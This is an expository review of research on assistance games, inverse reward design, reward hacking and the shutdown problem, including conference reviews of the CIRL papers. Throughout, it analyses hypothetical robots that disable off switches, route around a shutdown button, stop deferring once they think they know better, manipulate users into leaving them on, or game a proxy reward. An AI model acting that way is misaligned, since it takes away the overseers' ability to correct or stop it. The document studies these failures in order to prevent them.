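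P(θ | all proxies) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M̃₁) × … × P(θ̃_N | θ, M̃_N).

The proxies don't have to agree with one another. A robot arm's reward function for a room without a vase can put any weight on vases, because that weight has no effect there and doesn't change the formula's result.

Unlike the earlier tests, these involved people. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to set reward weights for five grid worlds. In another, 60 participants set the weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone designed rewards both one environment at a time and for all environments together. Participants found working on one environment at a time easier. It also took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments.

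Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to reward functions that participants had written for all the grid worlds together. This reduced regret compared with taking them literally, although writing a separate function for each grid world still worked better. In every case, R planned with the mean of its belief, so the improvement didn't come from cautious planning. IRD can evidently help an ordinary planner when training provides some evidence about every feature. In Lavaland, training provided no evidence about lava, so R had to rely on caution.

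In further studies, the separate method had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five features. With only two, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem. The method saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants saw the path that the robot was supposed to take and only had to find weights that produced it, whereas a real designer would first have to decide what good behaviour looked like.

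### Proxies that already fail in training

IRD assumes that the proxy worked reasonably well in the environment where H tested it. If it didn't, R treats the bad behaviour as β-weighted demonstrations of what she wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, identify this assumption and drop it. In one of their examples, rewarding the average speed of traffic can lead self-driving cars to block a motorway's on-ramps so that the cars already on it go faster. An IRD robot that knew of this behaviour in training would conclude that H probably approved of it.

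The method keeps H's proxy reward and adds a correction, which a neural network learns from her preferences. She compares R's behaviour under the current reward with that of a reference policy, such as one already in use. Where she agrees with the proxy's ranking, the method tries to leave the reward unchanged. Where she disagrees, it favours lowering the reward for the behaviour she rejected over raising it for the behaviour she preferred, because most reward hacking comes from proxies that overvalue something. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Because it produces a single corrected reward function, H doesn't need to supply a prior, but R no longer has an explicit representation of its uncertainty about the reward.

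*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) keeps some of IRD's caution by weakening the robot's learning updates where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. It covers both hand-written proxies and rewards learned from human feedback.

Such methods are still needed for newer agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with up to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds where the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. Training reliably raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden measure, and sometimes lowered it.

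Language models now also write reward functions. *RDA* (2026) uses an extended version of Singh and colleagues' definition of the task, in which a system receives an instruction and looks for the reward function that will train a robot to follow it. This is the forward problem of reward design, with a language model in place of H. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines how such functions fail and uses diagnostics from training to revise them.

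The IRD model would be a poor fit for a reward function that a language model wrote without testing it, because nobody would have approved any training behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, studied this situation in simulated pandemic regulation, insulin dosing and motorway driving. When they gave the language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the function it wrote was often no better aligned than one written with no description.

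They therefore used the language model only to choose the features, such as the share of the population in critical condition, and learned the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes. Like Mindermann and colleagues, they compared the outcomes that the remaining candidate reward functions ranked most differently. The resulting reward functions were much closer to the true reward than those the language model wrote directly, although the preferences came from simulations and another language model rather than people.

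## What conference reviewers said

NeurIPS, then called NIPS, published the reviews of the papers it accepted in these years. Four reviews of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) and three of "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) are therefore public. The two IJCAI papers have no known public reviews.

### The reviews of the cooperative game

All four reviewers of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first paper gave their confidence as 2. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, explain that this was the middle of three levels, below the one for experts, and meant that a reviewer had read the whole paper and understood it reasonably well. Reviewers also scored papers from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, but the public reviews omit those scores.

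The reviewers mostly liked the model. One praised it as a "general unifying framework" that covers both IRL and optimal teaching, and two others called it novel. They were less impressed by the theory. The second reviewer, whose opinion was "quite mixed", found the results straightforward and some of the proofs hand-wavy. The third didn't find the results particularly deep, and thought the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic and important the model was.

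The reviewers asked several good questions. The first reviewer asked whether the paperclip example works only because H and R have different abilities. It does depend on that difference. If both had the same batches to choose from, R could copy H. A batch that is best for every θ in some range is also best for the average θ in that range, so an expert demonstration would already get H the best possible second batch, and she would gain nothing by teaching. But teaching can also help when H and R have the same abilities. In the grid experiment, they steer the same robot, and instructive demonstrations still greatly reduced regret.

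The second reviewer found it strange that both players know the probability distribution over θ, and suggested treating it only as R's prior belief. That would be simpler, but H would still have to know the prior, because she can't plan what to teach without some idea of what R believes. The same reviewer wondered whether the experimental results might come from showing R only one path. That might explain them at least in part, because an expert who gave several demonstrations from different places would show R more of the map, and teaching would probably have less of an advantage.

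The third reviewer wanted more discussion of games with several equilibria. These games pose a real difficulty, as the reversed code for paperclips and staples shows, and Fisac and colleagues studied it the following year.

The fourth reviewer thought the paper well written but doubted its technical quality and novelty. The reviewer considered the proof of Theorem 1, the reduction to a single coordinator, either wrong or unclear, and didn't see how R could simulate a coordinator that gives H a decision rule. But the rule only specifies what H should do for each possible θ, so R can work it out without knowing H's actual θ. The reviewer also thought the proof of Theorem 3 mathematically unsound. Even if the written proof is flawed, anyone can check the paperclip example by hand. Another objection was that people in practice may not behave like experts demonstrating a task, which is close to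 what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were arguing.

Three of the four reviewers wanted a closer connection to practice. The first asked for an experiment with real data. The third complained that the first example didn't appear until page 6, and asked for real-world scenarios and a fuller explanation of the King Midas analogy. In the current version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the myth in a sentence and bring in the coffee-making robot in the introduction, so they may have taken some of this advice.

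None of the reviewers mentioned shutdown or catastrophic risk. None used the term "value alignment", although the abstract presents the game as a formal definition of that problem. The first reviewer described the game as a model for learning from demonstrations. These omissions aren't evidence that the reviewers disliked the subject, because the game has no off switch and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discussed the long-term future of AI in only half a sentence. The other half was about designing usable systems.

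### The reviews of inverse reward design

The three reviewers of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' "Inverse Reward Design" were more positive. The first thought the formulation "quite elegant" and was pleasantly surprised that, under one approximation, a proxy reward amounts to a set of demonstrations. This reviewer recommended acceptance and was the only one of the seven to mention value alignment. The main complaint was that the experiments used "simple toy MDPs", and the reviewer wanted to see the method applied to a real problem, with a reward function from a real person. Ratner and colleagues partly did this in 2018, when they had participants write the rewards.

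The second reviewer found the idea very interesting but the central derivation "very confused". The reviewer assumed that the normalising constant was the one in Bayes' rule, the total probability of the proxy, and couldn't see why the authors described it as a sum over proxies. The total probability is a sum over the possible true rewards, and R can ignore it because it is the same for every candidate θ. The authors meant Z(θ), which R has to account for because it varies with θ.

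The reviewer suspected that the notation was the only problem. After the authors replied, the reviewer reported understanding the section much better and updated the score "accordingly", presumably upwards. Shah and colleagues found that scores had changed little after authors responded the year before.

This reviewer also asked what prior over true rewards R should use, while accepting that a universal answer was unlikely. Neth's later criticism of the off-switch game depends on much the same question.

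The third reviewer found the paper well written but asked whether the maximum-entropy assumption was necessary, since the designer's reward function already narrows down the possibilities. The reviewer also asked whether the method could handle goals that people express in other ways, such as logical constraints, and noted that the reported improvement was obtained with a risk-averse planner. No reviewer asked for a comparison to show how much the planner contributed.

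The proceedings list Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper as an oral presentation. In 2016, the conference accepted 568 of 2,425 submissions and chose only 45 of them for orals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the cooperative game as a poster that year.

### Turning worries into conference papers

The authors made small additions to models that reviewers already knew. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), host of the AXRP podcast and a fellow student of Russell's, that the cooperative game was meant to extend the MDP "in the minimal way" to include a second player who doesn't know the first player's objective. Inverse reward design likewise reverses Singh and colleagues' definition of reward design.

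The papers present their results in forms that a machine-learning reviewer could assess. The first paper's abstract lists a reduction to a POMDP, a proof that behaving optimally in isolation is suboptimal in the game, and an approximate algorithm. Three of the papers also have an obvious baseline. One compares instructive demonstrations with expert ones, another compares a robot that learns from orders with one that always obeys, and the third compares a cautious robot in Lavaland with one that takes its reward function literally.

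The introductions move quickly between large fears and ordinary machines. The first paper opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine that people can't effectively interfere with. Within a page or so, it discusses a vacuum cleaner and a robot learning to make coffee. Milli and colleagues begin with a coffee robot that ignores orders and therefore won't sell. Their next sentence lists the risks of highly capable systems that disobey, from property damage and loss of life to potentially catastrophic threats to humanity. They also connect their question to "Do What I Mean" systems, which date to 1970 and try to follow a user's intent instead of the literal command.

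The conference keywords for the cooperative game paper were ranking and preference learning, game theory and econometrics, and active learning. Those for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design paper were multitask and transfer learning, reinforcement learning and planning, and Markov decision processes. All six describe the papers' technical content, and none refers to safety.

The abstract of "Inverse Reward Design" changed between the pre-proceedings and the conference page. The earlier version gives the example of a car that learns on clean roads and then drives too fast on snow, and describes the method as a step towards "preventing reward hacking". The later version uses new types of terrain instead of roads, which is closer to what the experiments tested, and says only that the method can help mitigate reward hacking.

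The table shows what each paper took from the informal debate and what it left out.

| Paper | Informal worry | Formal object | Quantity measured | What the authors dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | People give a powerful machine the wrong objective | A two-player game with a shared reward that only H knows | Regret, and how far R's inferred reward is from the true one | People with competing aims; how H and R come to agree on what actions mean |
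| The off-switch game | A machine disables its off switch | A cooperative game with one decision each | Δ, R's incentive to wait for H | Deception, coercion and repeated interaction; other ways for R to learn what H wants |
| Should robots be obedient? | A machine ignores orders, or follows mistaken ones | A supervision POMDP, simplified to independent rounds | Obedience and the autonomy advantage | Irreversible actions; any power for H to enforce an order |
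| Inverse reward design | A stated objective leaves something out | Inference of the true reward from a proxy and its training environment | How often the robot enters lava | Systematic mistakes by the designer; the cost of too much caution |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged many of these omissions. They described the off-switch game as standing in for situations that might involve many people and machines, communication, deception and physical coercion. They argued that its central lesson, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, would carry over. They were less sure about another simplification, that R can learn about its objective only from H's decision about the switch. If R had another source of information, they wrote, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

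The format also affected what readers were likely to notice. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at cautious planning for inverse reward design "totally failed", and that he took a long time to trace the failure to the arbitrary zero point of the inferred reward functions. He concluded that a designer who wants a robot to behave differently when it is unsure has to specify what it should do then, because the robot can't work that out for itself. He considered this one of the work's more interesting findings. The paper discusses reference points in an appendix, and none of the three reviewers mentioned that discussion.

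### The same result for two audiences

Hadfield-Menell gave a talk on the off switch in 2016 at a colloquium organised by MIRI, whose researchers wrote most of "Corrigibility". His slides show how he presented the work to people who already took the shutdown problem seriously.

Hadfield-Menell began with Sarah, a fictional AI researcher who thinks there is no need to worry about existential risk because people can just turn a troublesome system off. He then quoted at length Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility.

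The IJCAI paper opens with a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". It mentions "potential risks from misbehaving AI systems" but not existential risk. Outside the references, "corrigible" appears only in the related work section, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply it to agents that allow themselves to be switched off.

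The main theorem is the same in the talk and the paper, but the terms differ. In the talk, a rational H is a sufficient condition for "corrigible and functional" behaviour, which means that R neither disables the switch nor turns itself off. In the paper, R has a non-negative incentive Δ to let H switch it off. The paper's wording is more exact, because leaving a switch alone is only one part of corrigibility as Soares and colleagues defined it. The theorem doesn't cover deception, repairs or subsystems.

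Hadfield-Menell also spent much of the talk explaining why an ordinary reward function gives R a reason either to disable the switch or to shut itself down. He told the MIRI audience that for almost any reward function, the agent would be "either useless or dangerous". The paper covers this argument briefly, with a paragraph and a comparison with lightning.

The paper was milder than the talk, but it added the comparison with the value of information, the example of the toddler in the self-driving car, and the simulations of a designer who makes R more uncertain than it should be. The talk ended by advising that R's uncertainty needs to grow with H's tendency to make mistakes if R is to stay corrigible. The paper adds that uncertainty also has a drawback. The slides, however, include an H who consistently misjudges her own preferences, while the paper analyses only an H whose errors are random.

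A talk and a conference paper would differ in any case, because a talk has no room for a long section on related work. Hadfield-Menell may also have had new results by the time he and his co-authors finished the paper.

### How much did reviewing matter?

Peer review may have influenced what the authors wrote. When Filan asked about the limits on how well people can communicate their goals, Hadfield-Menell replied that this was part of the motivation for the first paper but "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". He thought that nobody can think through every situation a system might meet, so people can tell it only some of what they want. He connected this to existential risk, since a system may know a great deal about how to change the world and much less about which changes people would welcome.

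This is one author's recollection from about six years later, and he wasn't describing a paper that reviewers had rejected. There is also evidence that papers about shutdown could be published by 2016, at least if they included theorems. IJCAI accepted a paper with "off-switch" in its title and a quotation of Turing's fears on its first page. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, noted that Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions had appeared that summer at UAI, another AI conference.

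The public reviews can't settle the matter, because they cover only accepted papers. If reviewers rejected other submissions for dwelling on catastrophic risk, those reviews would not be public. Reviewing is also rather unpredictable. Shah and colleagues cite a controlled experiment at the 2014 conference that found reviewers often disagreed. One reviewer of the cooperative game paper doubted its whole contribution and another was undecided, so a different group might well have rejected it.

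The authors' reputations may have helped too. Reviewing in 2016 was double-blind, so the reviewers were not supposed to know that one of the authors had co-written the field's standard textbook, and nothing in the four reviews suggests that they did. But a preprint with the authors' names appeared in June, soon after the submission deadline at the end of May. The area chairs, who worked in pairs and made the decisions, knew who the authors were. A well-known name could have influenced them when a paper had mixed reviews, although there is no sign that it did. Shah and colleagues describe only the 2016 process, so their account doesn't cover the other three papers.

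Reviewers and authors may also have had different ideas of what the models were for. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to such games would meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself, because he thought existing inference methods could not track the necessary uncertainty. On that view, an experiment with real data would have been irrelevant. But the authors had claimed in their abstract that solutions to the game were "more effective in achieving value alignment", and they had offered an algorithm, so it was reasonable to ask whether it worked.

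### Reactions from safety researchers

People who worked on AI safety read the same papers as progress on long-term problems. Krakovna, a safety researcher, put the cooperative game paper first in her list of relevant papers from NIPS 2016, but she summarised it much as the reviewers had, as a way for people to teach a machine through instructive demonstrations. She also listed a workshop poster by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, "Should Robots Have Off Switches?", which was apparently an early version of the obedience paper. It was about the adverse effects of giving machines an incentive to comply. Most of the safety papers she found involved inverse reinforcement learning, and she hoped for more variety the next year.

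*Deep Safety* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's report on that year's conference, called the results of "Inverse Reward Design" encouraging but questioned, as the first reviewer had, whether they would extend beyond toy environments. The disagreements between sensors that reveal reward hacking in Lavaland could be much harder to spot in a complex setting. The report also warned of excessive caution, which none of the conference reviewers had mentioned.

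The same report covers a talk by the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow that is relevant to all four papers. He argued that a machine's uncertainty about human preferences is not enough to make it safe. Some inputs can make a learned model extremely confident in a wrong answer, and a machine searching for high reward might come across these inputs without anyone intending it to.

Other safety researchers worked on the mathematics. Wängberg and colleagues generalised the off-switch game in work that grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings that MIRI supported. They rejected some of the original paper's assumptions but kept the game and agreed that it captured an important dynamic. The precise model made this sort of criticism possible, because it is much harder to say which assumption to change in an informal argument about a robot fetching coffee.

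The off-switch paper was also aimed at AI researchers who dismissed the problem. Hadfield-Menell said that Russell kept running into the off-switch argument in debates, and that a fairly clear point about incentives "was not being recognized". Filan asked whether the paper had persuaded these researchers, and Hadfield-Menell answered, "Not really". He thought they had moved on to other concerns. He also thought some of them had mainly wanted to protect research funding from another collapse like the one after the hype of the 1980s, though this is an opponent's account of their motives. For the other side, he recommended a long blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which he regarded as effectively a reply to the off-switch game.

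He did think existential risk had become less taboo among AI researchers, arguably in part because of this paper and others like it. The Future of Life Institute report had already described long-term safety as "slowly going mainstream" in 2017, but it did not attribute the change to any particular paper.

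## When the robot's own model is wrong

In the Berkeley models, R leaves its off switch working because it can learn something about what H wants from her decision. R loses that reason if an error in its own model makes her decision look like a mistake, a case Ryan Carey examines in a paper. R also loses it if it can find out what she wants without her, a problem Yudkowsky calls fully updated deference.

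### A robot with a sign error

Carey starts from the idea that programmers want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, possibly including their own code. "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", which he first posted in September 2017, therefore examines what R does when its code contains a bug. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes him as an assistant research fellow there.

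Carey's model adapts Milli and colleagues' supervision POMDP, where R knows H's reward function except for θ. Carey adds the possibility that R has the function itself wrong.

θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. R can choose a safe option worth 1 to H, or a plan worth 2 − 52θ, which comes to 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. With 90% probability R has the correct reward function. With 10% probability it has a sign error and values the plan at 2 + 52θ. R updates its belief about θ from H's orders and assumes that she chooses at random less than 1% of the time.

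The faulty R calculates that the plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe option's value of 1, so R goes ahead whatever H orders. It would consider an order to take the safe option a mistake under either value of θ, so it learns nothing from the order. In 5% of cases, R is faulty and θ is 1, and H loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the game's average value, and the other 95% contribute at most 1.45. The game is therefore worth at most −1.05 to H, compared with 1.5 if R had no bug.

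Carey then lets H order R to shut down before it reaches the plan, for a reward of 0. This doesn't help, because the faulty R expects a reward of at least 2 from carrying on. R is uncertain about θ, as the Berkeley group recommended, but it is unsure only whether the plan is good or very good.

A hard-coded override helps. If R always shuts down when ordered to, H can order the safe option first and a shutdown second. A correct R obeys the first order and earns 1, and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. H could raise the average to 1.45 by using what she knows about θ and letting the plan go ahead when it is worth 2. That is almost as much as she would get from an R without the bug.

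The override works only if R has to pass the button. Carey next gives R a second route to the plan, without a button. The faulty R takes it because H might press the button on the first route, and R expects no benefit from letting her. The loss of 50 then recurs, and the average is negative again.

### Patching the reward

Carey tries to fix this by giving R a bonus of 100 for shutting down. R then shuts itself down whether or not it has the bug, which avoids the loss of 50 but also means H gets nothing from R.

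Utility indifference is a finer adjustment. In a simple version, R's reward for shutting down equals the utility it would have expected from carrying on after it reached the button. If avoiding the button lowers R's utility by even 0.01, R goes to the button and accepts the shutdown. If avoiding it raises R's utility by 0.01, perhaps because R can use the button's parts for something else, R avoids it and H can lose 50 again. The designer could adjust the reward to keep R exactly indifferent, but then nothing determines which route R takes. Breaking ties in H's favour would make R defer to her whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unresolved.

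He checks the games against four of the conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues had set.

| Condition | Design that breaks it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| R shuts down when H presses the button | A button without an override | The faulty R ignores the order |
| R has no incentive to prevent a press | An override with a way round the button | The faulty R takes the detour |
| R has no incentive to press its own button | A bonus of 100 for shutting down | R shuts itself down, faulty or not |
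| R builds only subagents that obey shutdown commands | Indifference with a small gain from the detour | The faulty R would discard the parts that carry out a shutdown |

No single design breaks all four. The third failure comes from the bonus, so it is a problem with that patch rather than with learning H's preferences. The negative averages also depend on Carey's numbers. With the same probabilities, the first game would have a positive value for H if the worst loss were below 29. But the faulty R would refuse to stop whatever the size of the loss, because it believes the plan is good under every θ. Carey shows that uncertainty about θ can fail to make R stop, but he doesn't estimate how often real programmers would make such an error.

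Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed misspecification as a topic for future work, and Carey accepts that their theorems hold for a robot with the right prior and reward function. He argues that even a prior broad enough to include the robot's own possible bugs would not remove the need for careful programming. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so programmers will use approximations, which would also have to be free of serious errors.

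He has the same criticism of the burn-in test from "Should Robots be Obedient?", in which R obeys for a while and checks whether H's orders make sense under its model. Suppose R's model of the world treats two actions as one, and R always performs the worse of the two. Each time H orders the better one, R records a correct prediction. R therefore passes the test with a perfect score, and from then on it performs the worse action when H orders the better one. If the better action were shutting down, R could ignore the shutdown order permanently.

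Carey would rather have shutdown depend on a small module whose code people can verify. The module should override the rest of the robot when the human gives the command. The robot should have no incentive to damage the module and a small incentive to keep it, even when much of the remaining code is wrong. Carey thought such a value-learning system was quite feasible, but he didn't build one.

### Learning without H

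Yudkowsky's objection applies when the robot has another source of information about its objective, even if there is no programming error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded that the robot might disable its off switch in that case.

The action in the off-switch section was worth either +10 or −10. Suppose R thinks the action is good with probability 0.6 and H decides wrongly 10% of the time. R then expects 5 from waiting for her decision. If R can instead disable the switch, find out by other means whether the action is good, and act only if it is, R expects 6, a gain of 1.

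Only part of this gain comes from the information. If R learned the truth but left the switch working, it would drop a bad action itself, but H would still block a good one 10% of the time, so the result would be worth 5.4. Disabling the switch adds the other 0.6, bringing the total to 6. If H never made mistakes, waiting for her would also be worth 6, and R would do better to wait if bypassing her reduced the payoff at all. In general, R bypasses H if its other source is more reliable than she is by enough to make up for that reduction.

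*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a robot that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and runs for the off switch, so the robot concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want themselves, so shutting down is better if they can achieve more than half of what the robot could. With a million possibilities left, they would need to achieve only a tiny fraction of what the robot could for shutting down to be better.

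So far this is an argument for deference, but the robot can also refuse to be switched off, keep learning until it knows which product people want, and then make that product. The robot estimates that this is better than either guessing or being shut down, unless people could do the job about as well as it could or learning takes a lot of resources.

If the robot can foresee that it will one day know enough to act alone, it has a reason to protect itself while it is still learning, so that it will still be running when that day comes.

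### Does a robot that knows better need a switch?

R and H have the same payoffs in the off-switch game, so an increase from 5 to 6 for R is also an increase for H. If R has learned what H wants and she is about to press the switch by mistake, letting her press it makes her worse off. By this argument, R is not failing when it stops deferring, because it does so only when it can learn nothing more from H's answer.

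In his replies in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell said that Yudkowsky's side had misunderstood the proposal. He argued that a robot becomes certain of a terrible objective only if its designers gave every better one a probability of zero. If its prior covered much more than three kinds of office supplies, the robot would remain uncertain, so it would ask permission, observe and act cautiously. *Human Compatible* expresses the same confidence that uncertain machines "will allow themselves to be switched off", a phrase quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

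He also objected to assuming that R can keep observing without consequences. Staying switched on to learn is itself an action, which R can propose to H. If R is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it can't be sure that she would agree, so it has a reason to ask. He saw no problem with R watching her if doing so is guaranteed to be harmless. Even with small errors in its prior, a robot whose objective gave people 99.9% of what they could have had would probably still serve them far better than they could serve themselves unaided.

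Yudkowsky replied that a robot can stop deferring while it is still uncertain. It stops once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, and then acts on the average of what it still believes. He thought that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave that average far from what they value. He agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full list of them. But if someone found the right rule, the machine could safely be left in charge and still wouldn't let its makers edit the rule, even to add a line of code they had left out.

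According to the blog post, the crux is whether R could end up with a wrong model of H that she can't correct. Suppose R's other source of information is wrong 30% of the time but R believes it is perfect. R still calculates that bypassing H is worth 6, but the true figure is 3, compared with 5 for waiting. An R that really does know better would reason the same way, so H can't tell from R's confidence which of the two she has. R disables the switch in both cases, although it would be useful to H when R is wrong.

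If R's model of H is right, H loses little when R stops deferring to her. If the model is wrong, more evidence may only make R more confident, as in Milli and colleagues' simulations where the model was missing features. A designer who could guarantee the right prior would have much less need for an off switch. Russell's argument is stronger before R has learned most of what it can, when uncertainty may keep R cautious even if its prior would eventually mislead it.

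### Relaxing the assumptions one at a time

Even with a good prior, small changes to the off-switch game can stop R from deferring. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers three, the first of which is to the number of rounds. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and R has two possible actions. R proposes the first, and H tells it to shut down. R learns that the first action is bad, but it may not have asked about the second. If there is a 10% chance that the second action is worth 1 per round, and H would otherwise reject it, staying on to ask has an expected value of 9.9 over the remaining 99 rounds. Shutting down is worth 0. R therefore skips the rest of the round and proposes the second action in the next. H can't force a shutdown in this version, so only R's incentives protect her.

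Part of the problem is that H has too few commands. An order to shut down has to mean both "don't do that" and "stop for good". If she can also say "wait", R learns from an order to shut down that no other action is worth trying either, so it has no reason to stay on.

The second change is to let H make mistakes. R will then sometimes overrule her, as in the single-round game. She is more likely to make mistakes when she has to judge a plan that runs over many rounds, so the post suggests asking her only about plans in which R checks with her before each simple action. But her work then grows with every round, so the third change is to add a penalty for using her attention. A household robot that asked permission before picking up a mug or touching a cushion would be nearly useless, so the best R will sometimes act without asking, although it may still stop if she tells it to.

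*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* also describes these failures as somewhat reassuring, because an R that won't shut down typically pauses or looks for more information and is unlikely to carry out the proposal that H has just rejected. The post suggests studying this "near-corrigible" behaviour instead of treating corrigibility as all or nothing.

A commenter on the post thought it should have focused on misspecification. R can cope with an irrational H if it has an exact model of her irrationality, but it goes wrong when its model of her errors or values is false. The commenter also doubted that people can always judge small actions safely. A person asked to approve single bits sent over an internet connection would not know what she was approving. The commenter added that a CIRL robot lets H correct its beliefs about its objective, but not the way it forms those beliefs.

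### Defining control

People in the debate had used "corrigible" to mean several things. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) set out to define a version of it for shutdown. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user. The user then asks it to stop or lets it continue, and the chatbot chooses whether to comply.

They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

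- Obedience means that it would shut down whenever the human asked.
- Vigilance means that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be worse off if it continues. The system has to ensure this, so it can't deceive her into leaving it on.
- Caution means that shutting it down would not leave her below a neutral level of utility, on average. Without this, it could make itself so indispensable that she would never want to press the button.

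Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the human is no worse off than neutral on average. Vigilance and obedience ensure that the system stops whenever continuing would be worse for her than stopping, so the outcome is at least as good as always stopping. Caution ensures that always stopping is at least neutral.

A system can also be shutdown aligned, meaning it stops whenever it ought to, whether or not anyone tells it to. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she wants, and does the opposite of what she says. It shuts down in exactly the right cases, but if she changed her mind and wanted above all to be obeyed, it would still disobey her. They prove that a system is both obedient and vigilance-ensuring if and only if it would remain shutdown aligned under every change of mind that leaves her vigilant.

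CIRL is meant to achieve shutdown alignment. By their Proposition 18, a CIRL robot does so if it knows the human's preferences and what she has observed, its own choice determines whether it shuts down, and she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Such a robot is close to the fully updated one that Russell was willing to accept. It serves the human as long as its model of her is right, but it doesn't leave her in control.

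Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that pursues any goal subject to the three requirements. They acknowledge that it is circular, because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could simply program the system to maximise it. They hope other methods can approximate the requirements. For instance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution.

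### Preferences about the button

"The Shutdown Problem" (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, examined why competent agents would fail such requirements. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the argument. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, such as being transitive, that it plans by working backwards from what it would do later, and that it has no objection to manipulating the button in itself. His first theorem is that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

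According to *The Law of Stop*, the three theorems together show a trade-off, because patience and the ability to tell options apart make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

This theorem doesn't apply neatly to R in the off-switch game. In Thornley's model, preventing a press shifts probability from one fixed prospect to another, much as if the switch went off at random. But when a rational H controls the switch, R can infer from a press that going ahead would have been bad, so preventing presses means going ahead in exactly those cases.

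Thorstad questions the last of Thornley's assumptions with a story about his dog. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but when he asks it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it and does. An agent's preferences might likewise depend on whether someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad also argues that the step from avoiding shutdown to causing a catastrophe needs more support, since a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals an agent might have.

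In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) return to the assistance game to study the shutdown problem. They attach a shutdown instruction to each of the robot's possible acts. The robot can block the instruction, cause a shutdown that nobody ordered, or defer. They look for conditions under which deferring is always better than the other two options.

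### Making deference the first priority

A designer could also stop relying on uncertainty and reward deference directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives R five separate goals in order of priority: waiting for H, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. R maximises a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. The first goal, U₁, is +1 if R waits and −1 if it acts or switches itself off, so failing to wait costs 2α₁. One condition on the weights is

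α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

where B is the largest size that the task reward can have. Doubling both sides shows that no possible gain in truthfulness, caution and task reward together can make up for failing to wait.

With such weights, R always waits for H in a single round, however confident R is and however often H makes mistakes. A workshop version describes this as the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The result is less surprising than the original theorem, in which R waits although nothing rewards it for waiting, because here the designer has built in an incentive to wait.

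This deals with Carey's sign error, provided the error is in the task reward. A faulty R would still value the plan at 54, but waiting and leaving the switch usable would outweigh that. The first two goals do much the same job as Carey's small verified module. They would need to be at least as reliable, because a sign error in U₁ would teach R to avoid waiting. Nayebi proves that small errors in the learned goals lead to only a small probability of failure, but the single-round version of the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible situation, and a sign error in the most heavily weighted goal would exceed any such limit. He also proves that if an adversary can modify R, no general procedure can determine whether the modified R will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited period are possible.

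Nayebi shows that a corrigible robot R can wait for the human H and still leave her worse off on average. To rule this out, he adds two assumptions about the human and the situation, vigilance and caution, which he takes from Carey and Everitt.

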